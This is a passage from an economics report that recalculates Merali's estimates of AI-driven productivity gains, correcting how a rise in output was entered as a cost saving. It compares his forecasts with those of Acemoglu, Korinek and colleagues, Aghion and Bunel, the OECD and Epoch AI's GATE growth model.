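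Economists measure this response by the elasticity of substitution. At zero, buyers use tasks in fixed proportions. At one, they buy enough of the cheaper task to keep its share of spending constant, and above one its share grows. The table below shows this report's own calculations, which apply the price equation from Korinek and colleagues to Merali's published inputs and hold wages and the cost of capital constant.

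| Elasticity of substitution | Productivity gain | Exposed labor's share of spending afterwards (11.3% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.5 | 9.7% | 7.2% |
| 1 | 12.2% | 11.3% |
| 2 | 19.9% | 26.0% |

Merali's figure is exactly right if the elasticity is two. Spending on exposed work would then have to more than double as a share of the economy while each piece of that work became 64 percent cheaper. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that the calculation holds the economy's task structure fixed. Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of 0.5 and note that published estimates range from below one to above one. They warn that first-order approximations may be too inaccurate for large gains, and they solve their model exactly. In their middle scenario, where AI cuts costs by 0.45 log points on 12 percent of the work, the exact gain is 2.9 percent, while the approximation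 gives 3.2 percent.

Merali argues that 19.9 percent may still be a lower bound because the formula leaves out faster research, but that omission does not justify counting a rise in output as a saving.

The table below varies the starting gain and the unit together, and keeps Merali's 8 percent annual trend, five-year horizon and other inputs. All the figures except the 19.9 percent are recalculated from his published tables.

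| Starting rise in output per minute | Entered as a rise in output | Entered as a log cost decline | Entered as a cost saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81.3% (regression intercept) | 19.9% | 11.5% | 7.2% |
| 50% (raw control average) | 14.5% | 9.3% | 6.4% |
| 6.7% (average time) | 7.0% | 5.5% | 4.3% |

The starting gain matters much less when gains are expressed as cost savings, which can't exceed 100 percent. The estimates in the cost-saving column range from 4.3 to 7.2 percent, or 6.5 to 11 times Acemoglu's 0.66 percent. As in 2024, a large part of the remaining gap comes from assuming that AI is cost-effective for every exposed task. Using Acemoglu's assumption that it is cost-effective for only 23 percent of them, the estimates would range from 1.0 to 1.7 percent.

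## What must hold outside the experiments, and how other forecasts differ

With the unit corrected, both of Merali's experiments imply a ten-year gain of about 7 percent, still ten times Acemoglu's figure. To extrapolate from a ten-minute translation or a half-hour memo, Merali has to make assumptions about the wider economy that neither experiment tested. He assumes that AI will help with the same set of tasks throughout the decade, that savings on short tasks carry over to whole jobs, that slow industries don't hold back fast ones, and that AI doesn't change the pace of research. Some of these assumptions make his estimates too high and others make them too low.

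### The fixed list of exposed tasks

Both calculations hold exposed tasks at 19.9 percent of the economy, which is an odd choice for a forecast about better models. In the 2024 version, Merali lets training compute grow 100,000-fold, which makes every exposed task cheaper but adds no new ones. If a future model could do a kind of work that the 2023 ratings left out, his total would not change.

This assumption lowers his estimates, possibly by a lot. Korinek and colleagues consider scenarios in which AI can affect 20, 30 or 50 percent of the economy's tasks by 2030. Using 30 or 50 percent in Merali's 2024 calculation, with his other inputs unchanged, gives a gain of 10.5 or 17.4 percent, respectively.

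People use AI for much less than it can do, however. Korinek and colleagues estimate from records of work done with Anthropic's model Claude that AI affects 14 percent of all tasks in practice. They assume that in mid-2026 people used AI for a tenth of the work within those tasks, so AI had a part in about 1.4 percent of the economy's work. Merali's calculation holds only if that share rises to 19.9 percent within the decade.

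A growing list of tasks also produces the most dramatic forecasts. Merali cites a 2024 paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh as an example of how much larger the gains could be if AI sped up research. But *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham 2025) summarizes their paper differently: growth accelerates because machines replace labor in ordinary production, and would reach about 18 percent a year if AI could do every task within 20 years. This is a reason to drop the fixed list whether or not AI speeds up research.

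### Short tasks, hard tasks and whole jobs

The tasks in the second experiment took 20 to 60 minutes, but a consultant's project can last for weeks. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, Merali acknowledges that AI's limitations may compound over projects lasting several days. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete ten steps without an error only about 60 percent of the time. The time saved must also be useful. A consultant who finishes a memo ten minutes early and then waits two days for the client's data delivers the project no sooner. Both problems would make the gain on a whole job smaller than Merali measured.

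Acemoglu's objection is about the kind of task rather than its length. He calls a task easy to learn if success is simple to observe and follows fairly directly from the action. Diagnosing and treating a persistent cough is hard to learn because the right answer depends on many details of the patient's situation, and it may be months before anyone knows whether the treatment was the best one. An AI system that learns such work from human examples may do no better than the average practitioner. Allowing for hard tasks lowers Acemoglu's own estimate by about a fifth, and the same proportional reduction would lower Merali's from 6.9 percent to 5.5 percent.

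Merali's experiments cannot settle this disagreement. He paid participants for quality, so he needed work that graders could score soon after it was done. Tasks that meet this requirement tend to be easy to learn.

The text-only chat window that Merali gave participants is a more likely explanation for his weak results on agentic tasks than a limit on what AI can learn. A task such as building a chart and emailing it is not hard to learn in Acemoglu's sense, since anyone can check whether the chart is right and the email has arrived. The results are therefore weaker support for Acemoglu than they first appear.

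Later progress supports that reading. By late 2026, AI agents, which operate software themselves, often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so long tasks with many steps are a much smaller obstacle than the 2025 experiment suggests. Acemoglu's point holds up better. A programmer can run a test to see whether code works, but no such test exists for a business strategy or a course of treatment, so success on long programming tasks is weak evidence that AI can do long tasks with no quick measure of success.

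### From chat windows to agents

Merali measured how fast people work alongside a model. When an agent does the whole task, the person only has to explain it and check the result, so a better model saves time in a different way.

If an analyst spends 25 minutes on a report with a chatbot, cutting that to 10 minutes would take 11 years of better models at Merali's rate of 8 percent a year. An agent reliable enough to write the report alone might cut it to 10 minutes immediately, if the analyst needs five minutes to give instructions and five to check the result. Further progress might then save very little, because checking would still take five minutes. A slightly less reliable agent might save nothing, because the analyst would have to redo the work. A steady percentage fall describes none of these cases well, so Merali's slope could be much too low for some tasks and too high for others.

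Training compute also explains less of what an agent can do, because an agent can work on a problem for hours and often gets better results by doing so. Merali notes that his slopes leave out the computing an agent uses while it works, which he says is "increasingly where capability gains are coming from". METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, makes the related point that a measure of ability has to account for spending where extra spending brings much better scores. An economic forecast has to do the same. If an agent saves 15 minutes of a $40-an-hour analyst's time, worth $10, but uses $5 of computing, half of the saving is gone.

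The formula can also be applied to agents, because Korinek and colleagues show that, as a first approximation, the TFP gain depends on how much the cost of a task falls and not on whether AI assists a worker or replaces one. A forecaster needs a new estimate of the cost saving that includes the cost of computing and checking. Based on field trials and leading firms, Korinek and colleagues assume savings of 26 to 36 percent in mid-2026, whereas a study they cite of conversations with Claude implies about 80 percent. (These percentages are converted from their logarithmic figures.) Merali's projected savings of 61 and 64 percent lie between these estimates.

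He has planned two projects that could narrow this range. The first, ECONbench, is a standing panel of consultants, data analysts, lawyers and financial analysts who will do standardized tasks whenever a developer releases a major model. Their results would show whether the yearly trend continues, although some of the improvement could come from panel members getting better at the tasks or at using AI. The second will repeat the scaling experiments on machine-learning research and scientific work lasting several days. No results from either project appear to have been published by early December 2026.

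### Slower industries and faster research

A drug company that designs molecules twice as fast still has to wait for clinical trials. If much of the economy works this way, slow tasks limit the value of speeding up the others.

That would undermine Merali's 20 percent, which depends on spending shifting toward exposed work, but not his 6.9 percent. Even if people always bought different kinds of work in fixed proportions, the least favorable case for AI, his 2024 inputs would give 7.5 percent, assuming wages and the cost of capital do not change.

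Both estimates require the workers whose time AI saves to find something else to do. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, US unemployment reaches 11.9 percent by 2030, compared with a normal 3.8 percent, because office workers struggle to move into other occupations. GDP is still 32.4 percent higher than it would be without AI, which is most of the 36.6 percent gain the scenario would produce if office workers' wages adjusted immediately.

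Merali argues that his estimates may be lower bounds, because they leave out any effect of AI on the pace of discovery. Both of his papers mention protein structure prediction as an example. The 2024 paper also cites a study of AI in materials research, but MIT has since said it has no confidence in that study's data.

Faster research would raise Merali's estimates, but perhaps not by much within ten years. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI adds to research by enlarging the economy and therefore the research budget. If GDP is 5 percent larger, TFP growth rises from 1.00 to about 1.05 percent a year. By 2030, the economy's stock of ideas is only 0.2 percent larger in their middle scenario and 0.6 percent larger in the extreme one. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because their model leaves out the possibility that AI research speeds up automation itself. Merali's lower-bound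 argument depends largely on that possibility.

### The forecasts side by side

The MIT Stone Center's calculator compares Acemoglu's inputs with those of Aghion and Bunel and of Korinek and colleagues. The table below adds Merali's two estimates and expresses every task-level gain as a cut in cost. The annual figures, computed from the published results, are the constant yearly rates that compound to each total.

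| Forecast | Tasks AI can affect | Share of those done with AI | Cut in cost per task | Labor share | Total TFP gain | TFP gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in 10 years | 0.07% |
| Merali, translators | 19.9% | 100% | 61% | 57% | 6.9% in 10 years | 0.67% |
| Merali, office workers | 19.9% | 100% | 64%, entered as a 175% rise in output | 57% | 19.9% in 10 years | 1.8% |
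| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.66% |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 60% | 0.7% in 6 years | 0.12% |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 60% | 3.1% in 6 years | 0.51% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 60% | 13.4% in 6 years | 2.1% |

Aghion and Bunel differ from Acemoglu mainly on how much of the economy AI can affect. Their estimate of that share is three times his, compared with 2.2 times for the profitable share and 1.5 times for the cost saving.

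Merali's first estimate is almost identical to Aghion and Bunel's only by coincidence. In their estimate, AI saves 40 percent on 30 percent of the economy, while in his it saves 61 percent on 19.9 percent. Combining their view of how widely firms will use AI with his view of how much it will save would give a forecast of 10.5 percent.

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's forecast on every input. AI does 4 percent of the economy's work in the modest scenario and 4.6 percent in Acemoglu's forecast, at about the same saving, though Korinek and colleagues expect the gain in six years rather than ten. Between their modest and extreme scenarios, the amount of work done with AI rises 7.5-fold, while the saving on that work about doubles. In these scenarios, how far AI spreads therefore matters more than how much it helps on each task, which is what Merali's experiments measure.

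The extreme scenario and Merali's 20 percent forecast have similar annual rates for different reasons. AI does 30 percent of the economy's work in the scenario but only 19.9 percent in Merali's forecast, which reaches a similar rate only because he counts a rise in output as a saving.

Extra investment makes GDP rise by more than TFP in all three scenarios. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger by 2030 and GDP is 8.3 percent larger, although TFP rises by only 3.1 percent. The 8.3 percent figure is not directly comparable with Merali's 6.9 percent.

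Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief, economists at the OECD, also begin with Acemoglu's method. They then combine the gains across industries that buy from one another, so slow industries can hold back fast ones. Their abstract, reproduced by the economics blogger himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か?*, gives a gain of 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year over the next decade, which compounds to between 3.0 and 9.4 percent. Merali's first estimate is within this range, as is his second once the unit is corrected, but 20 percent is far above it.

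### Can growth keep accelerating?

In Merali's calculation, more compute only makes AI better at the same fifth of the economy, so growth has to slow as the savings approach their 11.3 percent limit. GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, has no such limit because it connects compute and output in a loop:

1. Firms invest in chips and AI research, which gives them more computing power to train and run models.
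2. More compute raises the share of tasks that AI can do.
3. AI does those tasks in place of scarce human labor, so output rises.
4. Firms spend some of the extra output on more compute, and the cycle repeats.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in the GATE model may exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, and that growth above 30 percent a year requires automating 50 to 70 percent. The researchers had expected the loop to produce very fast growth eventually, but were surprised by how early it did so.

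The same amount of automation can have quite different effects in another model. AI also does 30 percent of the work in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, where GDP growth reaches 15.4 percent a year. One important factor is how easily the economy can add capital. If investors supplied unlimited capital at today's rate of return, GDP in that scenario would be 43 percent higher by 2030 instead of 32 percent. Their model also fixes the path of AI's abilities in advance, so extra output does not improve AI.

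Moll and Imas accept that a standard growth model can produce an explosion of this kind. When machines can replace workers, a shortage of labor no longer limits what additional machines can produce. They also expect AI's abilities to keep improving very quickly. Their objection is that double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years needs several other things to happen together:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
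- People keep spending heavily on the things AI produces.
- Firms invest enough, and find enough buyers, for the extra output.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively.

The condition about spending is the most relevant to Merali, and farming shows why it may fail. Machines greatly increased what each farmer could grow, but people did not want that much more food, so agriculture shrank as a share of the economy and further gains there now add little to growth. Moll and Imas expect people to keep spending on things that AI cannot fully produce, such as goods that need scarce physical inputs or services whose value comes from a human relationship. Merali's 20 percent figure depends on people not doing so.

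They have bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They argue against double-digit growth, but their baseline of 4 to 5 percent a year would still be a large gain over the recent US rate of about 2 percent. Merali's estimate of 6.9 percent over ten years is cautious by comparison, even allowing for extra investment.

### What productivity data can show

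In 2026, Federal Reserve staff economists found that AI had a small effect on productivity growth, which is evidence against very fast adoption. Merali's starting gain of 81.3 percent equals a 45 percent cut in cost, and if firms had already achieved that on all exposed tasks, TFP would be about 5 percent higher. An increase that large within a few years would be easy to detect.

The data cannot yet distinguish between the ten-year forecasts. The starting values that Korinek and colleagues use for mid-2026 imply a total TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.38 percent since 2024. Ordinary fluctuations in productivity could easily hide a gain that small. The gain is also about the same in all three scenarios, which later range from 0.7 to 13.4 percent.

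Early productivity figures may understate AI's eventual effect. The Asia Business Daily (2026) reports research by Kristina McElheran of the University of Toronto, who found that productivity at companies that use AI heavily first fell by about 1.3 percent, then rose after a period of adjustment. If this pattern is common, rapid adoption could temporarily hold down national productivity figures. But forecasters cannot assume that strong figures will always follow weak ones, because figures would also be weak if AI never delivered large savings.

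Almost all of the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027. Until then, the share of work people do with AI and the full cost saving on that work will be more informative than national productivity growth.
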